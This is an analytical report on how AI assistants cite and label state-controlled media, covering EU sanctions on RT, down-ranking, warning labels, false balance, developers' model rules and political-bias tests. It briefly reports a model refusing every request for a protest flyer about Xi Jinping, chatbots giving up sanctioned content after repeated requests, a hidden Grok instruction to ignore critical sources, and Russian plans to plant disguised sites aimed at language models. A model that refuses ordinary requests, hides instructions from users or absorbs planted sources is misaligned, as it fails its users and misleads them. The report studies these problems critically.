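The EU first imposed the ban on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/350* (2022) forbids "operators" to broadcast the listed outlets' content or help others broadcast it. The Council said Russia's leadership controlled the outlets and used them to justify the war. It intends the ban to last until the war ends and the outlets stop their propaganda against the EU. The list has since grown. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026)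 counts at least 17 Russian media entities and 69 affiliated people under EU sanctions as of March 2026.

A separate set of sanctions freezes the assets of listed people and organisations, including several media outlets. In *Frequently asked questions* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, argues that broadcasting a listed organisation's content gives the organisation something of economic value and is therefore also illegal. An operator in the EU should check both lists.

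The broadcasting ban applies to particular organisations, not to subjects or opinions. A newspaper can still report what the Kremlin claims, and the Commission accepts that journalists may use extracts from RT to show readers what it publishes. China's rules are much broader because they forbid separatist content no matter who wrote it. Even so, silently dropping RT to comply with EU law is censorship by the definition applied to Chinese models above. The operator can reduce the harm by telling users that it has left out some results and why.

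### Whether the ban covers chatbots

In October 2025 Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on who counts as an operator, and the Commission has updated its guidance, but neither text mentions chatbots.

The case concerned a German blog that allegedly posted videos from RT's German channel on four occasions in 2023. The blog's only income was about €60,000 in donations, and two of the defendants argued that the ban applied only to commercial activity. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) rejected that argument, defining an operator as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, regardless of how much they publish or whether they earn money from it.

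The Commission adopted this definition in its guidance two weeks later. Under the guidance, the ban also covers search engines, and news items and short video extracts count as content. The Commission had earlier taken the same view of search engines in an informal email to technology companies. Neither the guidance nor the email is binding, and the court had just rejected part of the older guidance as too narrow a reading of the ban.

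The Commission has also classified ChatGPT as a search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT is the first chatbot classified this way under the Act, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* gives January 2027 as OpenAI's deadline to comply. The Act doesn't define "operator" for the purposes of sanctions, but the classification makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT is nothing like the search engines in the sanctions guidance.

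The table below is an interpretation of these texts and not settled law.

| What the assistant does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Links to an RT article | Probably, since the Commission applies the ban to search engines that do the same |
| Summarises an RT article as ordinary news | Probably, because the ban covers "any content" in any form |
| Quotes a line from RT to illustrate what Russian state media claim | Perhaps not, if the allowance for journalism extends to assistants |
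| Links to an RT article reprinted elsewhere | Probably, since the German blog was also a third party, but the operator may not know where the text came from |
| Repeats wording learned in pretraining | Unclear, and much harder to trace to a banned outlet |

### What chatbots do with banned outlets

Most chatbots will supply the banned material when asked. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. According to The Insider, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full summaries with links and verbatim extracts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, refused at first but supplied the material after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that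 the chatbots sometimes supplied the material after reading web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

Reporters Without Borders takes Meta AI's refusals as proof that companies can comply, and wants the EU to open proceedings against those that don't. The refusals show that a company can block requests that name RT, but those are the easiest to catch, and Meta AI might still not recognise an RT article on another site.

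Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports an estimate by Insight News Media that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last three months of 2025. Insight News Media based the estimate on data from SimilarWeb, a company that measures web traffic. RT received 98,400 of the visits, the news agency RIA Novosti 72,200 and the news site Lenta.ru 61,200.

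The published figures add up to slightly less than the headline number. The exact figures total 278,300, and four more entries are listed only as "below 5,000", so the total must be less than 298,300.

These visits were a tiny part of the traffic to the largest sites, since RT had over 123 million page views in the same period. Smaller sites depended more on chatbots. Claude alone supplied close to 10% of the referrals (visits through links on other sites) to news-pravda.com, part of the Pravda network.

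The estimate doesn't measure sanctions breaches, because it doesn't show which countries the chatbot users were in. Nearly three quarters of Lenta.ru's traffic came from Russia, where the EU ban doesn't apply. The estimate also excludes people who read an outlet's claim in a chatbot's answer without clicking on the link.

### Down-ranking, and who keeps the list

Down-ranking leaves an outlet in the search results but moves its pages lower. Software can do this by multiplying each page's score for relevance to the question by a score for its source, as in the health-document experiment described earlier. The invented figures below illustrate a search about a disputed naval collision, in which pages on a state-controlled outlet's own site get a multiplier of 0.5.

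| Page | Relevance | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same state agency story, reprinted on an unlisted site | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Independent newspaper's report | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| State agency's own page | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Old article about the same navy | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

The independent report now ranks above the agency's own page, as the operator intended. Without that report and the reprint, the agency's page would come first despite the penalty, and the assistant could still use it with a warning. Excluding the agency in that case would leave only the old article, which is about something else.

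This advantage matters because so much independent reporting is unavailable to AI systems. FDD cites research by BuzzStream, a public relations software company, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. An operator that excludes state outlets without paying for access to newspapers may have very little to cite.

FDD recommends that each AI company keep its own index of state-aligned media, with help from regional experts, and rank those outlets lower, especially where independent sources exist. Maristany de las Casas prefers a shared repository, which the companies would build in working groups. It would include covert influence operations as well as open state media, and the companies would agree on how to treat each type. This collaboration could grow out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that OpenAI, Google and xAI have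 signed.

A company can correct its own index quickly and adjust it to its search engine. However, companies would probably classify a disputed outlet such as Al Jazeera differently, and users would have trouble finding out why. FDD considers state alignment "far more straightforward" to judge than bias, on the grounds that ownership, editorial independence and press freedom are objective factors. The long dispute over Al Jazeera suggests that editorial independence, at least, is not so easy to establish.

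A shared repository would be easier for outsiders to check and would help small developers that can't afford regional experts. But an error like Twitter's label on NPR could spread to every assistant at once, and governments would have a single body to lobby.

The companies could avoid some of both problems by sharing only the evidence. The shared file would record who owns an outlet, who appoints its managers, what is known about editorial control, and the date and source of each fact. Each company would then publish its own rule for ranking outlets based on those facts. A newspaper that objected to its treatment could see whether to dispute the facts or the rule.

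### Reposts and disguised sites

A list of state outlets' web addresses will miss copies of their articles on other sites, whether the operator uses the list to exclude outlets or to rank them lower. ChatGPT cited an RT article from an Azerbaijani website beside verified sources on alleged Ukrainian war crimes, which made the article look more authoritative. Grok also quoted X posts by RT journalists, whose accounts would not be on a list of news sites.

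Russian outlets also deliberately create mirror sites, which the Alliance for Securing Democracy describes as identical copies of banned websites at addresses that nobody has blocked yet. The Commission's guidance extends the ban to new addresses that the outlets control, but someone has to find those addresses before they can be blocked. ISD reported that sanctioned outlets remained largely accessible across the EU three years after the first restrictions.

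Operators can catch many reprints by comparing retrieved pages with the state outlets' own articles, much as Waight and colleagues searched for scripted news. This would probably have caught the Azerbaijani page, which carried RT's English text. The operator would need to keep a current collection of articles from the outlets it excludes and use it only for matching. Detecting translations requires software that compares meaning instead of wording, and such software is more likely to flag an independent article about the same event by mistake.

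Text matching doesn't work on new material written for a disguised site. Zaikova, writing for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, summarises a Bloomberg report on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation that runs influence campaigns. The documents describe plans for websites that imitate encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks to promote Russian narratives in search engines and language models. Some would resemble Wikipedia and target Armenia. A new site of this kind has no known owner and no earlier text to match. An operator could instead limit how much any recently created site with no named owner contributes to answers on contested subjects, although this would also penalise some honest new publications.

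### Keeping official statements

A blanket penalty on every source on FDD's list would also demote China's foreign ministry, even when the user asks for Beijing's position. The treatment should depend on the question, as two of FDD's own test questions show. An assistant asked for "Russia's stated justifications for the invasion" should use official Russian statements, while one asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine should look for sources with less of a stake in the number.

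When Maristany de las Casas asked about Ukrainian refugees, Gemini cited a report by Russia's foreign ministry on "terrorist crimes committed by the Kiev regime", which is good evidence only that Moscow makes the accusation.

Many questions combine events with a government's position. Another FDD question was which military technologies the United States has recently provided to Taiwan, and how Beijing has responded. ChatGPT cited Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese outlet with no obvious authority on either point, which FDD describes as a mouthpiece for Hezbollah. A better design would search for each part separately. The search on Beijing's response would apply no penalty to the Chinese foreign ministry, while the search on the technologies would rank independent reporting above both governments' accounts. US government records would still be useful in the second search as direct evidence of what Washington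 announced.

This approach works only if the software can tell a question about a government's position from a question about events, and it will sometimes get this wrong. An operator can test it with pairs such as "What does China say happened?" and "What happened?" and compare the sources it returns. In the EU, the ban on the listed outlets applies whatever the question, so an assistant there should take the Russian government's position from independent reports or from official sources that the sanctions don't cover.

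### What labels can do

A label keeps the source available but warns readers to be careful with it. Many chatbot answers don't include even a label. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos of 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it.

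Demos turned the claims into prompts in English, German and French and put them to models from five companies. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of responses. In 16.6% they endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9% they discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions. A label could help most with these responses.

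The rates may not apply to ordinary use. The claims were extreme (one was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies into meat products), and OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers. Mistral similarly said that the raw model in the study differed from its finished assistant.

In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) showed people an RT video containing election misinformation, with and without the kind of label that YouTube puts on state-funded channels. Labels could reduce the video's effect on viewers, but only when they were too prominent to miss. This evidence comes from online video and predates today's assistants.

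The result may not apply to assistants. A YouTube viewer watches one channel at a time, whereas an assistant can combine a ministry's claim and a newspaper's report in one sentence, so a label on a link may not show which part came from the ministry. But people can overlook a label in either setting, so a small icon beside a link is unlikely to have much effect, and a label inside a list of sources that readers have to open will probably have less.

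### Label wording

Maristany de las Casas wants labels to explain a source's origin, ownership and background. A label's wording determines how much of this readers learn. The first label below is the kind Twitter put on Chinese outlets, and the other two are possible replacements.

| Label | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "China state-affiliated media" | The outlet has some connection to China's government | What the connection is, and whether the government decides the coverage |
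| "Xinhua: the Chinese government owns it and decides its coverage" | Who controls the outlet | Whether that control matters for this claim |
| "The only source for this account of the collision is Xinhua, which the Chinese government controls. China's navy was involved." | Who controls the outlet, what interest that government has, and that nobody else has confirmed the account | Whether the account is true |

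Under the broad definition of state-affiliated media, the BBC would get the same label as Xinhua, with only the country changed. The shared label would suggest that the two are similar, but their difference in editorial control matters more. An accurate label for the BBC would be "publicly funded British broadcaster whose editors decide its coverage".

The third label is the most useful for a disputed claim. It has to appear in the answer itself because it refers to a particular sentence, and placing it there also keeps it with the text if the user copies the paragraph without the links. The second label is enough for an uncontroversial fact, such as the date of a summit. People would learn to skip long warnings if every routine fact carried one.

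Covert links need different wording because they are allegations. According to Maristany de las Casas, the US Treasury has tied the website SouthFront to the FSB, Russia's security service. "The US Treasury has linked this site to Russia's FSB" is better than "Russian intelligence site" because readers learn who made the allegation and can take the US government's interests into account.

An assistant should also keep legal notices separate from descriptions of who controls an outlet. The notice "Unavailable in the EU because of sanctions" describes an EU decision and does not indicate whether a particular article is accurate.

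### One test for every government

Labels can introduce slant. If an assistant attaches warnings to Russian and Chinese outlets but not to American ones under government control, users will reasonably conclude that the American outlets are independent. This objection applies to both sets of recommendations. Maristany de las Casas proposes that companies either block or label Russian state-attributed sources, and FDD frames its findings as a problem of propaganda from US adversaries. FDD also wants US federal agencies to buy only models that have passed tests for favouring state-aligned media over independent journalism. A government that enforces such a rule has an obvious reason to exempt its own broadcasters.

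The best reply is to publish one test and apply it to every outlet. Under State Media Monitor's 2025 classifications, Voice of America would be labelled as controlled by the US government, while NHK and the BBC would be labelled as public broadcasters with independent editors. The test should judge only the outlet and, unlike FDD's, ignore press freedom in its home country.

An even-handed test can label more outlets in one country than in another. China, for example, has far more state-controlled outlets than Norway. But a fair test can give a one-sided result if the company applies it only to rival countries' media. The company should publish every outlet it has assessed, including those that passed, and assess the most-cited outlets from each country first. It could also have a second group of raters classify some of the same outlets using the evidence on ownership and editorial control,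 with the names of the outlet and country removed. If the two sets of ratings differ consistently for one government's media, the first raters probably relied on something other than the evidence.

Operators could test whether their labels help readers by randomly assigning volunteers to see the same answer with no label, with a short label on the link, or with the explanation in the text. Some answers should contain false claims from state-controlled outlets and others true ones. The volunteers would then rate how likely each claim was to be true and try to recall who had made it. The experiment would need nearly 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief in a claim from 50% to 40% between two versions. A good label would reduce belief in the false claims much more than in the true ones. If belief in both fell equally, readers would only be learning to distrust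 the outlet, even when it was right.

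## Balancing national accounts or deferring to independent reporting

Exclusion, down-ranking and labelling determine which pages reach the model and what warnings come with them. The assistant still needs a policy for pages that contradict one another. It can balance the rival governments' accounts or defer to independent reporting.

### The case for balance

An assistant with users in both Buenos Aires and London can't treat either government's view of the Falkland Islands as the normal one. Britain governs the islands, while Argentina claims them and calls them the Malvinas. In a 2013 referendum, all but three of about 1,500 valid votes favoured staying British. Argentina answered that the islanders' votes could not decide sovereignty. The two governments disagree about which principle should decide the dispute, and they accept no common arbiter, so more reporting would not end it.

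When an assistant picks a side, the company behind it has made the choice. Newspapers pick sides too, but readers have many to choose from and usually know where each one comes from. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, supply the assistants that much of the world uses, and those companies' owners have their own interests. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for xAI's Grok included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. A rule that every significant account must appear makes such interference easier to spot, because outsiders can see when one is missing.

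Balancing national accounts can also help when the sources an assistant trusts most are wrong, because a user who sees the rival account may notice the error.

### The case for deference

In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Who fired it is a matter of fact that does not depend on any government's account. Within days Russia's defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been close to the airliner. In 2015 Russia's state-owned maker of Buk missiles said instead that a Buk had come from land held by Ukraine. A Dutch court found in 2022 that the Buk had come from a field controlled by Russian-backed separatists and convicted three men of murder.

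Giving every account equal space favors the government that makes up the most accounts. Russia's two incompatible explanations would together get twice as much space as the one the evidence supports, and a third would increase Russia's share further.

Outsiders can also check independent reporting. Journalists and amateur investigators traced the missile launcher's route from photographs and videos that anyone could re-examine. Independent outlets publish corrections, and their competitors gain by exposing their mistakes. A state-controlled outlet that contradicts its government's account of a missile strike is more likely to have its editor removed than to benefit.

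In Li and colleagues' experiment on territorial disputes, pooling the claimants' media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia. This is only limited evidence for deferring to independent reporting, because agreement with Wikipedia is a poor measure of accuracy on questions of legal status.

### How false balance misleads readers

False balance means presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The best-known study of it, *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined 636 articles on climate change that four large American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation explained it, although climate scientists largely agreed on the first.

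Experiments show that this kind of coverage can change what readers believe. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned more than 300 people to read different articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read claims both for and against a link were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided.

Telling readers where most experts stand may not be enough to stop balanced coverage from distorting their sense of how much experts agree. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Koehler told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues with strong agreement from issues without it,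 even though they had seen the same counts. In *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022), however, Imundo and Rapp found that a statement about the weight of the evidence could reduce the effect. An assistant should probably state which account the evidence supports and also give the other one less space.

Leaving a factual dispute unresolved can also discourage people from looking for the truth. In *Effects of Unresolved Factual Disputes in the News on Epistemic Political Efficacy*, Pingree (2011) found that readers became less confident that they could find out what is true in politics when stories only reported both sides' factual claims than when stories checked them.

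Most of this research concerns science, where experts can be counted, and readers may be warier of a defence ministry than of a scientist. The results may therefore overstate the harm of false balance in a dispute between governments. But they give no reason to think that readers will correct for it themselves, and current assistants do produce it. Alyukov and colleagues found chatbots presenting a claim invented by a Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

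### When independent outlets follow their government

A serious weakness of deference is that editorially independent outlets can still repeat their own government's errors. The political scientist Lance Bennett gave the classic explanation in *Toward a Theory of Press–State Relations in the United States* (1990). Under his "indexing" hypothesis, journalists match the range of views in their coverage to the range they hear in mainstream government debate. The news carries both sides when the two main parties argue about a war, but when they agree, criticism from anyone else largely disappears without officials having to order it. Bennett tested the idea on the *New York Times*'s coverage of US funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and found that opposition in the paper rose and fell with opposition in Congress.

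The coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons in 2002 and 2003 is the most damaging example. On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same day. Because the claim had come from the administration, citing the newspaper added almost no evidence, though it sounded like independent confirmation. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

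Other outlets did little better. The *Washington Post* ran more than 140 front-page stories that focused heavily on the administration's case against Iraq between August 2002 and the invasion in March 2003, according to a later count by its media reporter, Howard Kurtz. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons at the time of the invasion and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

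Hayes and Guardino (2010), in *Whose Views Made the News?*, analysed all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC in the eight months before the invasion. Bush administration officials were the most quoted sources, while opposition Democrats and anti-war groups were barely heard, which is close to what indexing predicts. But the networks often reported opposition from abroad, including from France and Iraq itself. Viewers therefore had access to a rival account, and Iraq's denial that it had weapons of mass destruction turned out to be true.

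Iraq's denial that it had weapons of mass destruction was poor evidence before the 2003 invasion, even though it proved largely true, because Saddam Hussein's government would have denied having them either way and had hidden some from inspectors before. The case is therefore a weaker argument for balancing national accounts than it looks. Better evidence came from the UN's nuclear inspectors, whose leader, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The Knight Ridder newspapers were also reporting doubts among American intelligence officials. An assistant that deferred to the most prominent newspapers would have been badly wrong, but one that looked for the best evidence could have answered the nuclear question fairly well. On chemical and biological weapons, the inspectors had found no stockpiles but couldn't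 account for everything, so the right answer was that nobody outside Iraq knew.

Defenders of the press reply that American journalists exposed these errors themselves. In May 2004 the *New York Times* wrote that some of its coverage "was not as rigorous as it should have been", and the *Post* published Kurtz's account that August. State-controlled outlets rarely do anything similar. This is a good reason to trust independent reporting on past events, but a weaker one during a crisis, since the *Times* published its note 14 months after the invasion.

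If indexing is right, coverage is likely to be narrowest when a country's main parties agree. An assistant should then look harder for independent reporting from countries with no stake in the dispute, and for reports by inspectors or investigators with direct access. For the Falklands, this would mean reading a Brazilian or German newspaper as well as the BBC, which is British even though it is independent of the government.

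The lesson of Iraq can also be taken too far. In early 2022 American officials correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Reporters, some of whom mentioned Iraq, pressed them for evidence, and Moscow denied having any such plan.

### A rule for each kind of claim

An assistant can split a question into its separate claims and use the approach that works best for each: balancing national accounts for claims about status and values, and deferring to independent reporting for claims about events. The forecast in the table is illustrative.

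| Kind of claim | What the assistant should do | Falklands example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Follow the best evidence and state how strong it is | Argentine forces landed on 2 April 1982 |
| Legal status | Attribute each position and report any rulings | Britain and Argentina both claim sovereignty, and the UN lists the islands as a non-self-governing territory |
| Values | Give the main considerations fairly, without a verdict | How much the islanders' wishes should count against Argentina's historical claim |
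| Forecast | Give a probability and the reasons for it | Argentina is very unlikely to control the islands by 2040, perhaps a 2% chance |

When an international court has ruled on a dispute, an answer should include the ruling as well as each government's position. In 2016 an international tribunal found, in a binding decision that China rejects, that China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain's continued administration of the Chagos Islands was unlawful, a non-binding opinion that Britain disputed. Leaving out either ruling would make the claims look more evenly matched than they were. Even if everything it writes is true, an assistant is slanted if it volunteers the ruling against China but not the opinion against Britain.

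Forecasts are where balance does worst, as a simple score shows. The Brier score for a forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability given, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An assistant that always answers "it could go either way" is in effect giving 0.5, and scores 0.25 every time. Suppose that the events users ask about, such as invasions and coups, happen in 10% of cases. An assistant that gives each a 10% chance will average 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Developers can use scores like this to find out whether a model's probabilities deserve trust. Without such a check, a precise percentage may make a guess look like knowledge.

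### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia's editors have argued for more than two decades about how to write neutrally on disputed subjects. Under their policy, *Neutral point of view*, they should represent fairly and proportionately all the significant views that reliable sources have published. They should not state opinions or seriously contested assertions as facts, or facts as opinions, so they should not write "some say" about something well established. This is close to sorting claims by kind.

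Under the policy's "due weight" test, the space a view gets depends on how prominent it is in reliable sources, not on how many people believe it. This answers part of the case for balance, because popularity in a large country is not enough to justify giving a claim space. But in late 2002, the claim that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons was very prominent in newspapers that editors would consider reliable, so an article that faithfully followed the policy would have repeated the press's error.

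An assistant can weigh evidence more directly than Wikipedia does, for example by giving a set of inspectors on the ground more weight than 20 newspapers quoting the same officials. But assistants lack the safeguard of having editors from different countries who can see each article and argue about it for years. An assistant's answer usually has one reader, who may be asking because they don't know the subject. Wikipedia's policy against speculation also excludes most forecasts, so its rules give little guidance on them.

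### Where the rule fails

Governments often disagree about whether a dispute is factual or political. A government that has lost the argument over an event can call the question political and ask for balance, while one with a contested legal claim can call it a fact. Accepting either label means choosing an answer before looking at the evidence.

Words such as "genocide" are the hardest cases because they combine a description of an event with a legal and a moral judgement. The US government declared in January 2021 that China was committing genocide against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's mass detentions there may amount to crimes against humanity. China denies both charges. An assistant can state the detentions as fact, because the evidence for them is strong, and attribute each legal label to whoever applied it. It should do the same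 for Gaza, where a UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide and Israel rejected the finding. If the assistant requires a court ruling before using the word itself, it should apply that requirement to both countries.

Splitting the claim doesn't always work. "Russia invaded Ukraine" describes an army crossing a border, and the description is no less accurate because Moscow prefers the term "special military operation". Place names leave no neutral option. In January 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". The Associated Press kept the older name while acknowledging the new one, and the White House restricted the AP's access to events. An assistant has to choose a name, and the one most widely used internationally is a reasonable default.

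Some events have no independent reporting to defer to. China tightly controls journalists' access to Xinjiang, and Israel barred foreign reporters from entering Gaza independently after October 2023. If an assistant treated the lack of outside confirmation as a reason for doubt, a government could weaken an accusation by keeping reporters out. The assistant should tell users who is restricting access and rely, with lower confidence, on whatever evidence remains, such as satellite images, leaked documents and local journalists' reports.

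Someone also has to sort the claims, so the objection about companies choosing sides still applies. Publishing the sorting test would help, because outsiders could then swap the countries in a question and see whether the assistant still treats it as the same kind of claim.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, comes closest to this rule. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to give context on moral questions without taking a side. It makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations such as genocide, which models should call wrong. This exception has limited use in disputes over genocide, because the accused governments usually deny that it happened rather than defend it.

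The Spec also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. Where several perspectives exist, the model should give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". In territorial disputes, the most widely accepted position may not be the one with the most evidence, and the Spec doesn't explain which criterion should take priority. Its instructions on objectivity also don't have separate categories for legal status or forecasts.

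OpenAI's Model Spec treats refusing to discuss a sensitive subject as an agenda in itself, and gives the Tiananmen Square massacre as an example of a subject that models should discuss plainly. That rule is a guideline, the easiest kind to override. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can also change the objectivity rule. In one example, a company tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and the model complies without telling the user. A state broadcaster could presumably give similar instructions on a border dispute, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception.

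OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a promise that the company won't use its own hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help with leading questions such as "Which towns has Russia liberated?" The notes mention no change to the objectivity rule.

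Askell and Carlsmith take a similar approach, in less detail, in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training. They want Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics, to prefer neutral terms, and to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". That last condition would be a good defence against false balance if developers applied it to the evidence, since investigators may agree about a missile even when two governments contradict each other. The constitution also lets operators change these defaults within limits. Its stated aim is for people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair, a phrase that suits left-right disagreements within one country better than disputes between countries such as Britain and Argentina.

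Other developers have published less. Under Google's guidance for its Gemini app, the assistant should respond with a range of views when a user asks for its opinion. xAI publishes system prompts for Grok. In the July 2025 version for Grok 4, it told the model to find sources "representing all parties" for current events and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. This policy calls for balance but does not distinguish between state-controlled and independent outlets. Mistral does not seem to have published comparable guidance.

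None of these documents appears to have a rule on state-affiliated media or territorial disputes. Their general principles would cover many cases, but a developer could follow them and still treat Xinhua and the BBC alike.

### The US order on neutral models

Western governments also put pressure on developers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these principles must pay to remove its model.

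The order is much narrower than China's rules, which bind every public service and forbid particular political content. An American company can avoid it by not selling to the government. But the order may have wider effects, and Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* predicts that the changes companies make will reach their public products. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised Claude's neutrality while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". However, the company had been training models on related traits since early 2024.

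The truth-seeking principle seems sensible, and an assistant that followed the best evidence on events would satisfy it. But the government is both the customer and a party to many disputes. The order's criticisms mostly concern race and gender in the United States, and it does not require any position on foreign policy. Still, it describes one political programme as a dogma and lets the government decide what counts as "neutral". A supplier worried about a contract might hesitate over an answer that calls an American strike unlawful, even if no official asks for a change.

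### What domestic tests leave unmeasured

Developers measure political neutrality mainly with questions about American politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The test used 500 prompts on 100 topics, and Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI drew the topics from US party platforms and cultural debates.

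Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair making a similar request from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Other judges gave broadly similar results, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet on 92% of the samples compared.

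Anthropic states that its political even-handedness test focused on US politics and did not assess international contexts. It still includes such a test in its report on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

A model can do well on a test about American politics and still treat governments very differently. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, compared the 94% score with the findings on Chinese state media and on refusals to criticise governments. The contrast is sharpest for refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, whereas the Claude Sonnet model in the Oversight Board's test refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping. The tasks were different, so both results could be right, but they show that a low refusal rate on American politics is no substitute for a test on China or Saudi Arabia.

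These tests also don't compare a model's answers across languages. Nor do they examine which outlets the model cites or how it treats state-controlled sources in its search results.

A deeper problem is that even-handedness scores measure symmetry rather than accuracy. When users ask for arguments for or against higher taxes, or British sovereignty over the Falklands, a model should argue both sides equally well. But a model that argued equally well that Russian-backed forces did and did not shoot down MH17 would also score highly, even though it would have misled someone. Anthropic separately reports how often answers acknowledge opposing views. Among the four models that did so most often, the rate ranged from 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 31% for Llama 4. On a settled question of fact, a higher rate could mean more false balance.

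A geopolitical version would therefore need two scoring rules. For questions about status and values, the evaluator would write requests from each government's side, in that government's language, and score whether the answers are of equal quality. For questions about events, the evaluator would ask the same question several times, with each wording favouring a different government, and score whether the answers reach the same conclusion and match the evidence. The events should include some that embarrass Western governments and some that embarrass Russia and China. The two scores should stay separate, because a model that balances the governments' accounts on every question would do well on the first and badly on the second, and an average would hide the low score.

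## Two worked answers, on Taiwan and on sanctions

"Is Taiwan part of China?" contains at least five smaller questions: who governs the island, which states recognise its government, what the United Nations has decided, what the governments involved claim, and what people in Taiwan want. Evidence can settle most of these, but not which government has the better legal title. An assistant that sorts claims by kind should therefore attribute claims about legal title to whoever makes them and state the rest as fact.

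### What the primary texts establish about Taiwan

The ROC government holds elections, collects taxes and commands the army on Taiwan and the smaller islands of Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. The PRC has never governed any of them. Beijing's own Anti-Secession Law of 2005 describes reunification as a task yet to be accomplished, which comes close to conceding, against Beijing's interest, that the PRC does not govern Taiwan. An assistant can therefore state who governs the islands without relying on Taipei's claims.

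Nauru's switch to Beijing in January 2024 left twelve states that recognised the ROC. The number changes every few years, so an assistant should look it up each time. The foreign ministries in Beijing and Taipei each publish a list of their diplomatic partners. If a state appears on both lists, one is out of date, because Beijing won't keep relations with a state that recognises Taipei. Recognising the PRC as China's government doesn't commit a state to Beijing's view of Taiwan. When Canada recognised the PRC in 1970, for example, it only "took note" of that view.

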